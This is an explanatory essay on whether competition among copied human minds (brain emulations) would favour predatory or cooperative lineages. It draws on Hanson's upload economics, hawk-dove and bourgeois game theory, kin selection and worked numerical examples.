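# Would competition among copied minds reward predators or cooperative workers?

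## What changes when minds can be copied

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind as software. Researchers would scan a brain closely enough to record its nerve cells and the connections between them, build a computer model from the scan, and run it. A good enough model would think and act as that person does. Such a model is usually called an emulation, or em for short, or, in older writing, an upload. Nobody has made one, even of a fly. Economists and philosophers have still argued about emulations for more than thirty years, mostly because anyone with a spare computer could copy them like other software. Some kinds of mind would then copy more than others and would soon make up most of the population. The dispute is over whether those would be ruthless minds that seize what others hold or hard-working ones that trade and keep their agreements.

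*If Uploads Come First* (1994), by the economist Robin Hanson, compares emulating a brain to porting an old program to a new machine. A programmer who knows the language can port a program without understanding how it works. Similarly, engineers might emulate a brain while knowing little about how it produces thought. They would need a good model of its small parts, such as cells or synapses, and a map of how those parts connect.

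An emulation also differs from an imitation in that it reproduces the brain's parts. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a long technical survey of the field, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) say that a simulation gives the same outputs as the brain it models, while an emulation gives them through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. This distinction matters because anyone who predicts that copies of trustworthy people will do well is assuming that the copies will be trustworthy too, even in situations the original never met, such as a chance to rob a stranger with no risk of discovery. A copy that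 only imitates how an honest person talks may not meet that assumption.

A 2026 dispute over a virtual fly was about this difference. In March the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly body that reached food, stopped to groom itself and ate, controlled by a model of about 140,000 fly neurons. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the method. A handful of the model's neurons steered movement routines that the team had trained separately, and learning, hormones and internal states were largely missing. Within weeks the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team had connected the wiring of a nematode worm to a digital fly body and trained the combination to walk, as the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter reported in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A simulated fly's ability to walk is therefore weak evidence that a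 fly's brain controls it. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 survey, agreed that the company's fly was not a full copy.

As of late 2026, wiring maps are the most advanced part of brain emulation research. In September an international consortium published the complete connectome, or wiring diagram, of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. The map covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), which calls it the largest whole-brain map to date. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many, according to Zanichelli and colleagues' companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. By 2025, the largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail was about a cubic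 millimetre, and proofreaders had fully checked 104 of its neurons. Recording brain activity is harder still. As of that survey, nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, cell by cell, even in a worm that has about 300. After hobbyists connected the new fly map to video games in September, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies", explaining that the map gives the number of connections between two cells but not their exact strength and delay. In November Stanford announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, a model to be trained on data that scientists plan to collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported doubts about its feasibility. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes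 human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away".

That timetable is a problem for Hanson's forecasts, which assume that emulations would arrive before anyone could write software of human ability from scratch. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) still expected artificial intelligence to be less than halfway to human level when the first emulations ran. AI has moved much faster than that. This hurts his wage predictions most, because they need a long period in which emulated humans are the best workers available. The argument about selection requires only minds that can copy themselves and that differ in how they behave.

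### Copies, lineages and clans

A copy starts with exactly the memories and mental habits of its original, then lives its own life. Suppose a laboratory scans a contract lawyer at forty. All the copies that ever descend from that scan form her clan. If one of them spends ten years on tax law and then makes a thousand copies of itself, that copy and its thousand copies form a lineage, which is a branch of the clan. Branches can diverge, so the tax lawyers may end up greedier or more scrupulous than the rest of the clan.

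Selection is the change in a population that follows when some kinds of mind copy more than others. It doesn't require anyone to plan it. In Hanson's 1994 account, the population first comes to consist of copies of the few original people whose values best suit rapid copying. After that, values change only as fast as minds drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. Any predators that won the early competition would therefore be copies of people who already existed.

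Selection acts on ordinary humans too, but slowly. Raising and training a child takes about twenty years, and the child may not end up sharing the parent's values. Hanson thought the world was changing too fast for such a process to catch up. Copying removes the delay. A copied lawyer can practise law on its first day. It also begins with all of the original's values, including any taste for hard work or cheating, whereas a human child is also influenced by another parent, a school and friends. How fast a lineage grows then depends on how many computers it can pay for and whether the law lets it grow. Hanson argued that lenders would speed up growth further by seeking out and financing the minds most likely to repay.

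Selection among copied minds may be slower and messier than perfect inheritance suggests, because copies are identical only at the moment of copying. Hanson suspected that a member of a million-copy family would try hard to differ from the others, in values as well as in manner. He pointed to identical twins, who in his account differ more when they grow up together than when they grow up apart. Hardware would also slow selection. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale simulation would need one to three petabytes of memory, about as much as 3,500 to 10,000 of the largest graphics chips their survey mentions. If each copy needed that much hardware, minds could copy themselves only about as fast as companies can build data centres, so fast selection would require much cheaper machines.

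### A lineage that grows 5 percent faster

Suppose a lineage makes up 1 percent of the population and grows 5 percent faster than the rest in each round of copying. Its ratio to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and becomes 1.05ⁿ to 99 after *n* rounds. The lineage reaches half the population when 1.05ⁿ equals 99, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 rounds. That is about three months at one round a day, or some 2,350 years at one round per human generation of 25 years.

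For much of that time the growth looks harmless. The lineage has about 4 percent of the population after 30 rounds, 16 percent after 60, and 90 percent by round 139. If it started at one in a million, it would still need only about 283 rounds to reach half, three times as long for a start ten thousand times smaller. The size of the advantage matters more. With an advantage of 1 percent per round, the lineage that started with 1 percent of the population would need about 462 rounds to reach half. The advantage is relative, so the rest of the population may be growing too.

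The arithmetic is the same whether the lineage earns its 5 percent or steals it, but how long the 5 percent lasts may well differ. When thieves are 1 percent of the population, there are 99 potential victims for each of them. When they are half, there is only one, who is probably better protected. Minds that prosper by dealing honestly with their own kind have few partners early on and plenty later. An early lead can also fade for other reasons. Hanson expected that uploads who copied themselves wildly, just because they liked having copies around, would become more numerous for a time and then lose out in both wealth and numbers to lineages that copied when it was profitable. The constant 5 percent is a simplification, and much of the disagreement about copied minds is about how that number would change as the population changed.

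### Two forecasts, three questions

There is a serious case for expecting the lineages that seize what they want to win. Force depends most on numbers and coordination, and copying makes both easier to get. A thousand copies of a mind that has already talked itself into a plot may need little persuading to join. A soldier with a recent backup risks losing only the experience gained since it was made. Lying may also get easier, because people's faces often give them away and an upload might control its face at will. Hanson warned that if pirates stole a single copy of an upload, millions of illicit copies might end up working as slaves, so a successful theft could bring in a workforce as well as money. An unscrupulous lineage can also work and trade like everybody else until a good opportunity comes.

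The rival forecast is that copying would favor cooperative workers, because somebody has to pay for each copy. In a peaceful economy the money comes from wages and loans, and it goes to minds that are useful and that repay. Hanson adds that wages would fall to what the most willing workers accept, so hard workers would crowd out the rest. Copying also encourages honesty. Copies are so alike that lenders can learn something about all of them when one cheats, and Hanson suggested that lenders might refuse any upload with a copy in its family that had defaulted on purpose. Unlike a human swindler, who ruins only one reputation, a swindler in a large clan could cut off credit for a million relatives, which gives them a strong reason to watch one another.

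Hanson saw cheap soldiers as one more kind of cheap labour and did not think they guaranteed that force would win, since attack might still cost more than defence. That seems right, but his own case for cooperation needs the same caution. A clan's reputation restrains it only if victims can identify the clan, survive the theft and refuse to deal with it again, and copying alone guarantees none of these. A clan that could take everything at once would have little reason to protect its reputation.

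"Will the winners be cooperative?" also combines several questions that can have different answers. It can mean how copies treat each other or how they treat outsiders, and people often confuse either with whether the winners' lives are good.

Copied minds could cooperate closely with one another and still prey on outsiders. Members of a clan copied from one gifted fraudster might share their money and never cheat or inform on one another, while selling worthless insurance to everyone else. Such a clan is cooperative internally, but it is also a predatory variant, a lineage that grows mainly by taking what others hold. Its loyalty even helps the fraud, since an ordinary gang has to worry that a member will talk. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects ems (brain emulations) to trust their clans more than people now trust their families. He also expects nepotism, the favouring of one's own clan,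 to become a worse problem than family nepotism is today and to need strong policies to suppress it. Some later writers imagine a superorganism, a group of copies whose members will end their own existence for the group's aims. We could infer very little from that loyalty about how the group would treat outsiders.

A clan of copies might also be scrupulous with customers while its members fight bitterly over the same jobs. Hanson allowed in 1994 that some clans would be very loyal while others fought constantly, and by 2016 he expected successful clans to keep their members from arguing or competing. A clan's treatment of outsiders could vary too. Other clans are customers, suppliers and possible enemies, so it has practical reasons to keep their goodwill. Ordinary humans, who in *The Age of Em* live comfortably on the margins of the new economy, might have property and not much else to offer.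 A clan could therefore rob humans even if it had dealt fairly with other clans for centuries.

A lineage's growth depends on how many copies it makes and keeps running, so how those copies feel affects growth only where the feeling changes what they do. The fraudsters might live in great comfort on what they took, while an honest clan might work twelve hours out of every subjective day for little more than the cost of its own hardware. The clan's members might love the work or merely be unable to stop. Hanson believes that most ems would think it good to be an em. Knowing whether fraudsters or honest clans had won would not tell us whether he is right.

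## When fighting pays and when ownership is respected: game theory from 1973

The males of many snake species wrestle each other without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but hold back when a rival turns and exposes its side. This restraint is puzzling because animals that win fights tend to leave more offspring, so natural selection might be expected to favor unrestrained fighting. Biologists usually explained the restraint as good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, doubted that this was enough and asked whether restraint could benefit the individual that shows it. The same question applies to copied minds, with extra copies in place of offspring.

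Their answer uses the evolutionarily stable strategy, a way of behaving that, once common, no rare alternative can outdo. A strategy here is only an inherited rule and needs no planning. When nearly everyone follows one rule and a few newcomers follow another, the newcomers meet almost nobody but the majority. If they do worse against the majority than its members do against each other, they die out. If they do equally well, the common rule is stable only if it does better against the newcomers than they do against each other.

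Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. Winning earned 60 points and a serious injury lost 100. A "Hawk" attacked dangerously until it was injured or its opponent fled. A "Mouse" never attacked and ran from anyone who did. A "Retaliator" fought harmlessly until someone attacked it, and then attacked back. A lone Hawk among Mice averaged 80 points, while Mice averaged 29 among themselves. But Hawks averaged −19.5 against each other, and a Mouse among Hawks averaged 19.5 by running away, so a population of Hawks was unstable. Retaliators did better, averaging 29 among themselves, while a Hawk that met them averaged −18.1.

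Mice do just as well as Retaliators when they live among them, because nobody starts a fight, so the share of Mice can drift upward. Once it passes 7 percent, the most common type becomes the "Prober-Retaliator", which occasionally attacks and keeps going if it meets no resistance. Similarly, occasional fraud might become profitable in an economy of honest workers as more of them stopped defending themselves against it.

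### Hawks, doves and the price of losing

Later work mostly uses a simpler game, which Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, set out. Two equally strong individuals want the same prize, worth V. A hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it wins or gets hurt. A dove only makes a show of strength and retreats from an attack. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning V or of losing the fight, which costs C. Two doves settle the matter without injury, and each has an even chance of the prize. The average payoffs are:

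| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk earns | (V − C)/2 | V |
| A dove earns | 0 | V/2 |

The prize simply exists in this game, whereas economists later studied contests over wealth that somebody first has to produce.

Suppose hawks make up a share *p* of the population and everyone meets at random. A hawk then earns *p*(V − C)/2 + (1 − *p*)V on average and a dove earns (1 − *p*)V/2, so the hawk's lead is (V − *p*C)/2. The lead shrinks as hawks spread, so a predator's growth advantage need not last. With V = 2 and C = 6, the lead is 1 − 3*p*. It is close to 1 when hawks are rare, 0.4 when they are 20 percent of the population, and zero when they are one third. Beyond that, hawks do worse than doves, so the population settles at one third hawks. In general, the stable share of hawks is V/C when V is less than C.

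If losing a fight lowers the payoff by only 3, the stable share of hawks rises to two thirds. If it lowers the payoff by 1, which is less than the prize, a hawk still scores 0.5 more than a dove when everyone else is a hawk, so doves disappear.

| Cost of losing (V = 2) | Stable share of hawks | Share of meetings that become fights | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | one third | one ninth | 0.67 |
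| 3 | two thirds | four ninths | 0.33 |
| 1 | all | all | 0.5 |

A population of doves would earn 1 each in every row, but hawks would invade it. Making fights less harmful can leave everyone worse off because so many more individuals then fight, as the fall in payoff from 0.67 to 0.33 shows.

Maynard Smith and Parker allow "one third hawks" to mean either that a third of individuals always fight or that every individual fights a third of the time. Among copied minds, the first case would mean that some lineages were predators and others were not, so customers and lenders could try to learn which were which. In the second case they would have no peaceful lineage to find, because every lineage would fight some of the time.

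The mathematics fits copied minds better than the animals that inspired it. Maynard Smith and Parker's conditions for stability hold exactly when each strategy reproduces itself unchanged, without genetic mixing. They wrote that "nothing general can be said" when inheritance is sexual.

Copied minds differ most from animals in C, the harm from losing a fight. For an animal, C is mostly death or maiming, and a backup would spare a copied soldier most of that loss. Maynard Smith and Price thought that a long-lived species, whose members have many future chances to mate, would fight even more cautiously than their simulated animals, and they represented such a species by raising the penalty for injury from 100 to 500. A backup has the opposite effect, because a mind can fight without risking its long future. If backups cut C from 6 to 1, a population that was one third hawks would become all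 hawks.

But C includes everything a lineage loses when it loses a fight. Victors might seize its computers, a court might fine it or order the deletion of its backups, and lenders might cut off its relatives. Backups reduce none of these losses. Whether C exceeds V would depend largely on courts, creditors and armed neighbours.

Hawks can win in other ways too. Maynard Smith and Price found that Hawk became stable when they raised the chance that a dangerous move would cause serious injury from 10 to 90 percent, because whoever struck first usually won. An attack that could disable all of a rival clan's computers at once would have the same effect. Hawk also won when the penalty for retreating was as large as the penalty for injury, as for an animal with only one chance to breed.

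### Why intruders retreat

In real contests, one party has usually got there first. Maynard Smith and Parker added the rule of fighting when you are the owner and retreating when you are the intruder, which biologists later named "bourgeois". To isolate its effect, suppose that each contestant is the owner in half of its contests, and that ownership makes neither the contestant stronger nor the prize more valuable.

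With V = 2 and C = 6 again, an individual in a bourgeois population gets 2 as owner and 0 as intruder, an average of 1. An invading hawk also gets 2 as owner, because the intruder retreats. As intruder it meets an owner who fights, so it gets (2 − 6)/2 = −2, and its average is 0. An invading dove gets 1 as owner, because neither side fights, and 0 as intruder, an average of 0.5. Both average less than 1, so neither can spread. The bourgeois population never fights and earns as much as a population of doves, which hawks could invade.

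The rule can also replace the mixture of one third hawks and two thirds doves. A few bourgeois newcomers earn 0.67 there, the same as everybody else. But they average 1 when they meet each other, while the hawks and doves together average only 0.33 against them. The newcomers need a little luck at first, and then they grow faster than the rest.

These results hold only if losing a fight does more harm (C) than the prize is worth (V). An invading hawk averages (3V − C)/4 against bourgeois opponents, who average V/2 among themselves, so the hawk does better whenever C is less than V. With V = 2 and C = 1, it averages 1.25 to their 1. Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, reached a similar condition for a game in which the winner is whoever persists longer. If backups and weak courts made losing a fight much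 less harmful, they would weaken respect for property as well as favouring hawks.

The opposite rule, giving way as an owner and fighting as an intruder, would be just as stable. If everyone followed it, the payoffs would again be 1 for the common rule, 0 for a hawk and 0.5 for a dove, because the calculation is the same with the two labels swapped. An owner who stood its ground would meet an intruder who expected it to leave, and the fight would do more harm than the prize is worth. Either rule is stable because both sides know who will yield.

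Maynard Smith and Parker still thought nature was unlikely to produce the reverse rule, in which the owner gives way to the intruder. Owners usually have more to lose, because they have explored the territory or built the nest. A population that began by ignoring this difference could evolve a rule that the animal with more at stake persists, but it couldn't evolve the opposite. The reverse rule would also discourage anyone from making things. Gintis (2007), in *The evolution of private property*, uses models of this kind to explain the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more because one has it. An owner who values the thing more will fight harder for it, which gives an intruder a reason to leave. Econlib (2013) quotes his example of two sparrows that spent days building a nest in his garden. An equally strong pair would have an even chance of taking it. If stealing paid, no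 sparrows would build nests, and they would soon die out.

Other differences could settle contests too. Maynard Smith and Parker mention skin colour, which has nothing to do with fighting ability, but if it decided contests, some individuals would nearly always win. The same mathematics would also allow a convention that ordinary humans yield to emulations, or that small clans yield to large ones.

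### Butterflies, baboons and the propertyless

Field experiments give the bourgeois rule fairly good support, at least for brief contests. Males of the speckled wood butterfly compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor, where they mate more often. In the study that Gintis describes, an intruder always left, even if the owner had arrived only seconds before. When the researcher tricked two males into acting as if each had arrived first, their contest lasted ten times as long as usual. Maynard Smith and Parker describe a similar experiment with swallowtail butterflies in California. A biologist let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks, then released both there on the same day, and they had a long, damaging fight.

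Copying a mind could produce this situation by accident. Two copies of a woman who owns a house would both remember buying it, so each would consider herself the owner and have no reason to yield. They would need some other basis for agreeing on who owns it, such as a contract the woman signed before she was copied.

An experiment with hamadryas baboons tested whether owners win only because they are stronger. A male spent 15 minutes with an unfamiliar female while another male watched, and when the second male entered, he did not interfere. The researcher later reversed the males' roles with a different female, and again the male who arrived first kept her. Strength can't explain both results. In food-can experiments on the same species, possession protected animals that were roughly equal. Males never took the can from other males, but dominant males took it from subordinate females two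 thirds of the time. Dominant females took it from subordinate ones half the time, mostly when the gap in rank was three places or more.

In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* (1987), the biologist Alan Grafen identified a gap in the theory, which is that V and C depend on what everyone else does. Suppose an animal needs a territory to breed, territories last, and hardly any are vacant. If everyone respects ownership, an animal without a territory will almost certainly never breed, so it loses very little by risking death in a fight. The prize is also larger, because whoever wins a territory can expect to keep it. C therefore falls towards zero while V rises, and the bourgeois rule breaks down. Grafen called this the desperado effect.

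The effect depends on people being stuck on the losing side. A rule that the young yield to the old avoids it, because the young will be old one day and so have something to live for. Among copied minds, a rule favouring whichever clan came first would not avoid it, because a clan scanned in the tenth year can never become one scanned in the first. Respect for ownership might hold while companies kept building computers that newcomers could hope to buy or rent. If building stopped and old clans owned everything, minds that couldn't find paid work would be in the position of Grafen's desperados.

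Humans follow ownership rules too, though it is unclear where these rules come from. In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson put people in a virtual world where they could forage and fight for items worth cash. Whoever arrived first was more likely to win when the items lay in patches, but when the items were spread evenly, costly fights were rare and no such convention appeared. Children seem to learn the rule gradually. Econlib, quoting Gintis, describes a day care study in which attempts to take a toy occurred 11.7 times an hour among toddlers and 5.4 among preschoolers. Toddlers treated their own recent possession of a toy as a claim to it but ignored other children's claims, while preschoolers recognised both.

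The evidence on the endowment effect is weaker. *Against Endowment Theory*, a law review article, argues that the effect vanishes when experimenters change their procedures to rule out other explanations. Research on the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, found that some people don't show it, and Evonomics, an economics magazine, suggests that people may learn it in market societies. This dispute matters less for emulations than it might seem, because a scan of an adult would record learned habits along with inborn ones. But selection could still remove their habit of respecting owners if it no longer gave them an advantage.

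### Helping copies and helping everyone

Hawks, doves and bourgeois individuals treat strangers and copies alike. Under Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton proposed in 1964, a tendency to help relatives spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the recipient, *c* is the loss to the helper and *r* is their relatedness. Suppose one hour of a helper's time saves somebody else three hours, so *b* = 3 and *c* = 1. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so *rb* is 1.5 and a tendency to help them spreads. Cousins have a relatedness of one eighth, so *rb* is 0.375, which is too little. Copies have a relatedness of 1, so a tendency to help them spreads whenever the help saves the recipient more time than it takes the helper.

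That result holds only if the help reaches copies. If ten equally large clans mix at random and the members of one clan help everybody they meet, only one act of help in ten goes to a clan-mate. For each hour the clan spends helping, it gets back 3/10 of an hour. Each of the other nine clans also receives 3/10 of an hour without spending any time, so the helpers fall behind them by the whole hour.

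For this reason biologists usually measure *r* as how much more likely than chance an individual is to meet its own type. *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (Baker, Dall and Rankin, 2012) gives the probability that a type making up a share *f* of the population meets itself as *r* + (1 − *r*)*f*. The ten clans that mix at random have *r* = 0, even though each meets its own members a tenth of the time. Helping everyone is advantageous once *r* exceeds one third. A clan with a tenth of the population would then meet its own members more than four times in ten. A clan whose members mostly worked together in the same data centre could reach that rate without checking anyone's identity.

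Some real clones seem to do roughly this. Uematsu, Yang and Foster (2025), in *The kin-selected context of dueling in horned aphids*, studied insects that reproduce by cloning and butt heads over feeding sites on bamboo leaves. In 42 of the 75 duels whose contestants they genotyped, both aphids came from the same clone. Relatedness affected neither the length nor the result of a duel, so the aphids apparently didn't recognise their kin. The duels were still gentle, lasting about three minutes with no observed injuries. When the ages differed, the older aphid won 83 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that duelling lets aphids find out, with little effort or risk, which of them can make better use of the site. So even exact copies may compete over scarce things, and a young aphid that gives up its place benefits genetically through its older relatives.

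The other way to direct help to copies is to recognise them. Copies of a human mind could ask one another about private memories or exchange secret keys, and a mind that helped only its own clan would satisfy Hamilton's rule in any population, however mixed. These tests could fail, though, because a stolen copy would know the same secrets, and so might an outsider who had questioned a copy.

### When hawks meet hawks

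Alan Grafen worked out in 1979 how meeting their own type more often affects hawks and doves. *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games* (Bergstrom 2000) notes that his model can be read as a population of clones that make more copies the more they earn. Each type's average payoff is *r* times what it earns against its own type, plus 1 − *r* times what it earns against a random member of the population. Hawks earn less under this rule because they meet one another more often, while doves earn more.

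If every lineage either always fights or never does, hawks and doves do equally well when the share of hawks is V/C − *r*/(1 − *r*). With V = 2 and C = 6, a relatedness of 0.1 cuts that share from one third to two ninths. Hawks disappear once *r* reaches V/(V + C), which is 0.25 in this example and 0.67 if the harm from losing a fight, C, is only 1. Assortment can therefore keep out hawks even when backups make losing less harmful, but it has to be strong.

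The result changes if a mind can fight on some occasions and yield on others. Fighting then becomes rarer as relatedness rises, but it stops completely only when *r* reaches 1.

| Relatedness (V = 2, C = 6) | Share of hawks, if lineages always fight or never do | How often each mind fights, if behaviour can vary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 22% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 20% |

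Two relatives who each fight one time in ten will both fight in only one meeting in a hundred, so their aggression gains something from strangers and rarely harms the family. Human copies would surely be flexible enough to fight only occasionally, so they could keep up a low level of predation even at a degree of relatedness that would wipe out pure predators.

The right-hand column also follows from assuming that each individual values its relative's payoff at *r* times its own, which is how people usually describe Hamilton's rule. For lineages that always fight or never do, this assumption gives the wrong answer, 20 percent instead of none at a relatedness of 0.25. Bergstrom explains that the rule is reliable when costs and benefits add up, as they do when one person helps another. A hawk's payoffs don't add up this way, because its gain depends on whether the other side yields. Reasoning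 that copies will be gentle because each "cares" about the others can therefore mislead even when it correctly predicts less fighting.

Reputation doesn't always encourage peace. Baker and colleagues added "eavesdroppers", who fight opponents that lost their last encounter and avoid those that won. In most cases this made individuals more aggressive, because winning deterred later challengers. Doves took over completely only when relatedness was high. Hanson expected lenders to watch for dishonesty, which would make a bad record a disadvantage. If onlookers watch for weakness instead, a record of violence helps. Parties that meet repeatedly can also use threats to extort, a possibility that game theorists analysed much later.

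Assortment provides much less protection when clan members can recognize one another. In the earlier example of ten equal clans that mix at random, with V = 2 and C = 6, suppose that nine clans never fight, while members of the tenth share with one another and attack outsiders. The predators earn 1 in a tenth of their meetings and 2 in the rest, an average of 1.9, while members of the other clans average 0.9. Hawks that couldn't tell clan-mates from strangers would average only 1.6, so sharing within the clan makes predation more profitable.

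This success would not last if the other clans copied it. If all ten attacked all outsiders, members would average −1.7, and a clan that avoided fights with outsiders would do better. If the clans instead followed the bourgeois rule towards one another, each defending its own property and leaving that of others alone, their members would average 1. A clan that kept attacking all outsiders would then average 0.1, because owners would fight back.

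If C, the harm from losing a fight, were 1 instead of 6, the same predatory clan would average a payoff of about 1.2 and spread. C is the harm that the victim can do to the attacker, so it can differ between victims. The bourgeois rule could therefore be stable among clans while giving no protection to people who could not fight back.

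## Hanson's 1994 forecast: selection for willing workers

Someone would have to pay for the computers that run copied minds, whereas the prize in the hawk-dove game already exists. Hanson wrote *If Uploads Come First* during his first year as a graduate student in economics to work out who would pay, and for which minds. He started with a simple case with little regulation, as economists usually do, and concluded that copies of a few people willing to work for very low pay would fill most jobs.

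### A contract lawyer and her copies

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who has become an upload and doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original will keep her possessions, her spouse and her job, and the copy will start with nothing. She agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether it can earn enough for some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can even borrow the price of its own computer and start in debt. So there is some income above which she will keep agreeing to more copies.

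As an example with invented numbers, suppose 100,000 human contract lawyers each earn $100,000 a year, and clients will keep spending the same $10 billion a year however cheap the work becomes. An upload does the job as well as a human and runs on a $50,000 computer that lasts ten years. The copy repays a loan for the computer, at 10 percent interest, with about $8,100 a year. Energy, cooling and repairs cost another $1,900, so the copy's subsistence wage, the pay that just covers the cost of running it, is $10,000 a year.

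Suppose also that the lawyer thinks a copy's life is worth living at $20,000 a year. The first copies earn almost $100,000, so she agrees to more, and each one lowers the wage a little. Human lawyers leave the trade when they can no longer live on the pay. The copying stops when the wage reaches $20,000, with 500,000 copies of her at work. Then a second, equally good lawyer becomes an upload and will accept $12,000. Copies of the second lawyer multiply until the wage falls to $12,000. The first lawyer makes no more copies, since she would not consider their lives worth living, and her existing copies leave the trade as their computers wear out.

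| Lowest pay that a capable upload accepts | Copies at work | Share of pay owed to the lender | Left for the copy after its running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 500,000 | 41% | $10,000 |
| $12,000 | 833,000 | 68% | $2,000 |
| $10,000 | 1,000,000 | 81% | nothing |

Hanson's forecast requires only a few people like the second lawyer, but enough that they can't agree to hold wages up. A clan that had the trade to itself could limit its own numbers and keep the wage high. Hanson expected some clans to centralise their decisions about copying to do this, partly to recover the cost of training. Years later he told the technology site Gizmodo that the wage in any job would be the cost of running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulated minds to compete. If training one lawyer cost $200,000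 and 800,000 copies shared the cost, it would come to 25 cents each, so competition between clans affects the wage much more than training does.

Hanson also expected copies of one person to think alike, which would hurt them in trades that need new ideas, though a large number of standardised lawyers might find it easier to build a reputation. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. New workers learn mostly from their colleagues, which takes time. If no upload had the right training, lenders could still finance copies to learn the trade, as long as the expected wage covered the cost.

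Some of Hanson's critics accept this mechanism. In the Malthusian model, population growth pushes wages down to subsistence. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib, calls the model a colossal failure for biological humans but agrees that it would work if people could copy minds like software. The research group Epoch AI makes a similar argument about artificial workers, but adds that new technology might keep wages up for a while by making each worker more productive. The example leaves out this effect because it assumes that clients spend a fixed amount.

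The falling wage gives clients in the example more than eight times as much legal work for the same money, but the human lawyers lose their whole income. Hanson argued that total wealth would rise enough to make almost everyone better off, provided that people owned shares in many businesses and didn't rely on their wages. Somebody with a stake in the firms that lent to uploads could stop working and still get richer. If voters demanded action, he preferred taxing uploads and giving the proceeds to people who lost out, rather than banning copying. He noted that this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich, at least if each copy counted as a person.

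### Which lineages end up with the wealth

Hanson admits that few productive people today would work for subsistence pay, so wages would stop well above that level if preferences stayed the same. But the copied population would not be representative of people today. *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart 1990), which Hanson drew on, models natural selection acting on what people want. In its equilibrium, only the preferences that best promote survival and reproduction remain, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, an American religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century, as the sort of minority that might eventually dominate among ordinary humans. Among uploads, the equivalent minority would be copies of the few people who, in his words, "value life even when life is hard".

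The candidates most likely to repay their lenders would be capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". If a lender in the example expects the wage to drop from $20,000 to $15,000, copies of the first lawyer might then give up and stop paying, while copies of the second would carry on. Hanson thought someone might use drugs or torture to produce the values employers wanted, restarting from the same saved mind after each failure. He didn't advocate this, and suspected ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

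Hanson expected selection to favour whatever gives a lineage the greatest long-run financial return, because money buys copies. Even a lineage willing to work for little therefore gains by saving. The second lawyer's copies each have $2,000 a year left over, and if they save it instead of spending it on comforts, every 25 of them can buy one new computer a year without borrowing. If a weekly day off costs a copy $500 in lost work but makes the other days productive enough to bring in an extra $800, a lineage that takes the day off grows faster than one that never rests. Selection would therefore remove only the leisure that doesn't raise a lineage's income. It would also disfavour copying for company when that loses money, since an extra copy that earns $9,000 and costs $10,000 to run makes the family larger and poorer. *The Age of Em* has much more about the hours and personalities that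 might result.

Attitudes to death would also change. Suppose the lawyer can send ten copies to try ten new markets, at $10,000 each, and one will probably succeed and bring in $150,000. The other nine will run out of money, and their landlords will evict them from their computers. Someone who thinks of each eviction as a death will refuse, and her lineage will miss a $50,000 gain. Hanson expected selection to favour people who think eviction is not much worse than forgetting a party because they were too drunk.

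Whole lineages would need to be more careful than single copies. *Evolved Preferences*, a 1997 paper by Hanson, cites work by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley on investors who reproduce asexually, much as uploads would. Selection among them favours people who are very patient, judge the odds accurately and aim for the highest average growth rate of their wealth, which is different from aiming for the highest average wealth. Suppose a bet wins 60 percent of the time and pays as much as the stake. A lineage that stakes everything on every round has the highest average wealth, but its chance of surviving ten rounds is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Staking half makes its wealth shrink by about 3 percent a round in the long run, and staking a fifth makes it grow by about 2 percent. So a clan with 800,000 copies can risk a few of them freely but should never risk them all. By this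 standard, a war that usually succeeds but sometimes destroys the whole clan is a bad bet, however much the clan usually gains.

Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, found that accurate investors come out ahead when people can trade in advance on every possible event. When they can't, irrational optimists may bid up the price of some assets until accurate investors choose to save less and eventually disappear from the market. The investors in these models also cannot steal. Where minds can steal, selection for long-run return favours honest workers only if honest work has a better return than theft.

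### Why short people don't kill tall people

Hanson considered the possibility that uploads would refuse to repay their loans and seize everything else by force. He noted that our children could also refuse to repay their student loans or to pay for Social Security, and that short people could revolt tonight and kill all the tall people. Such revolts are rare, he argued, because short people know that the blond might be next, and because some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, ethnic minorities ruled by others, and slaves. He therefore advised letting uploads live, work, lend and trade among ordinary people, and warned against banning them to space or the seas, taxing them especially heavily, or treating them as property.

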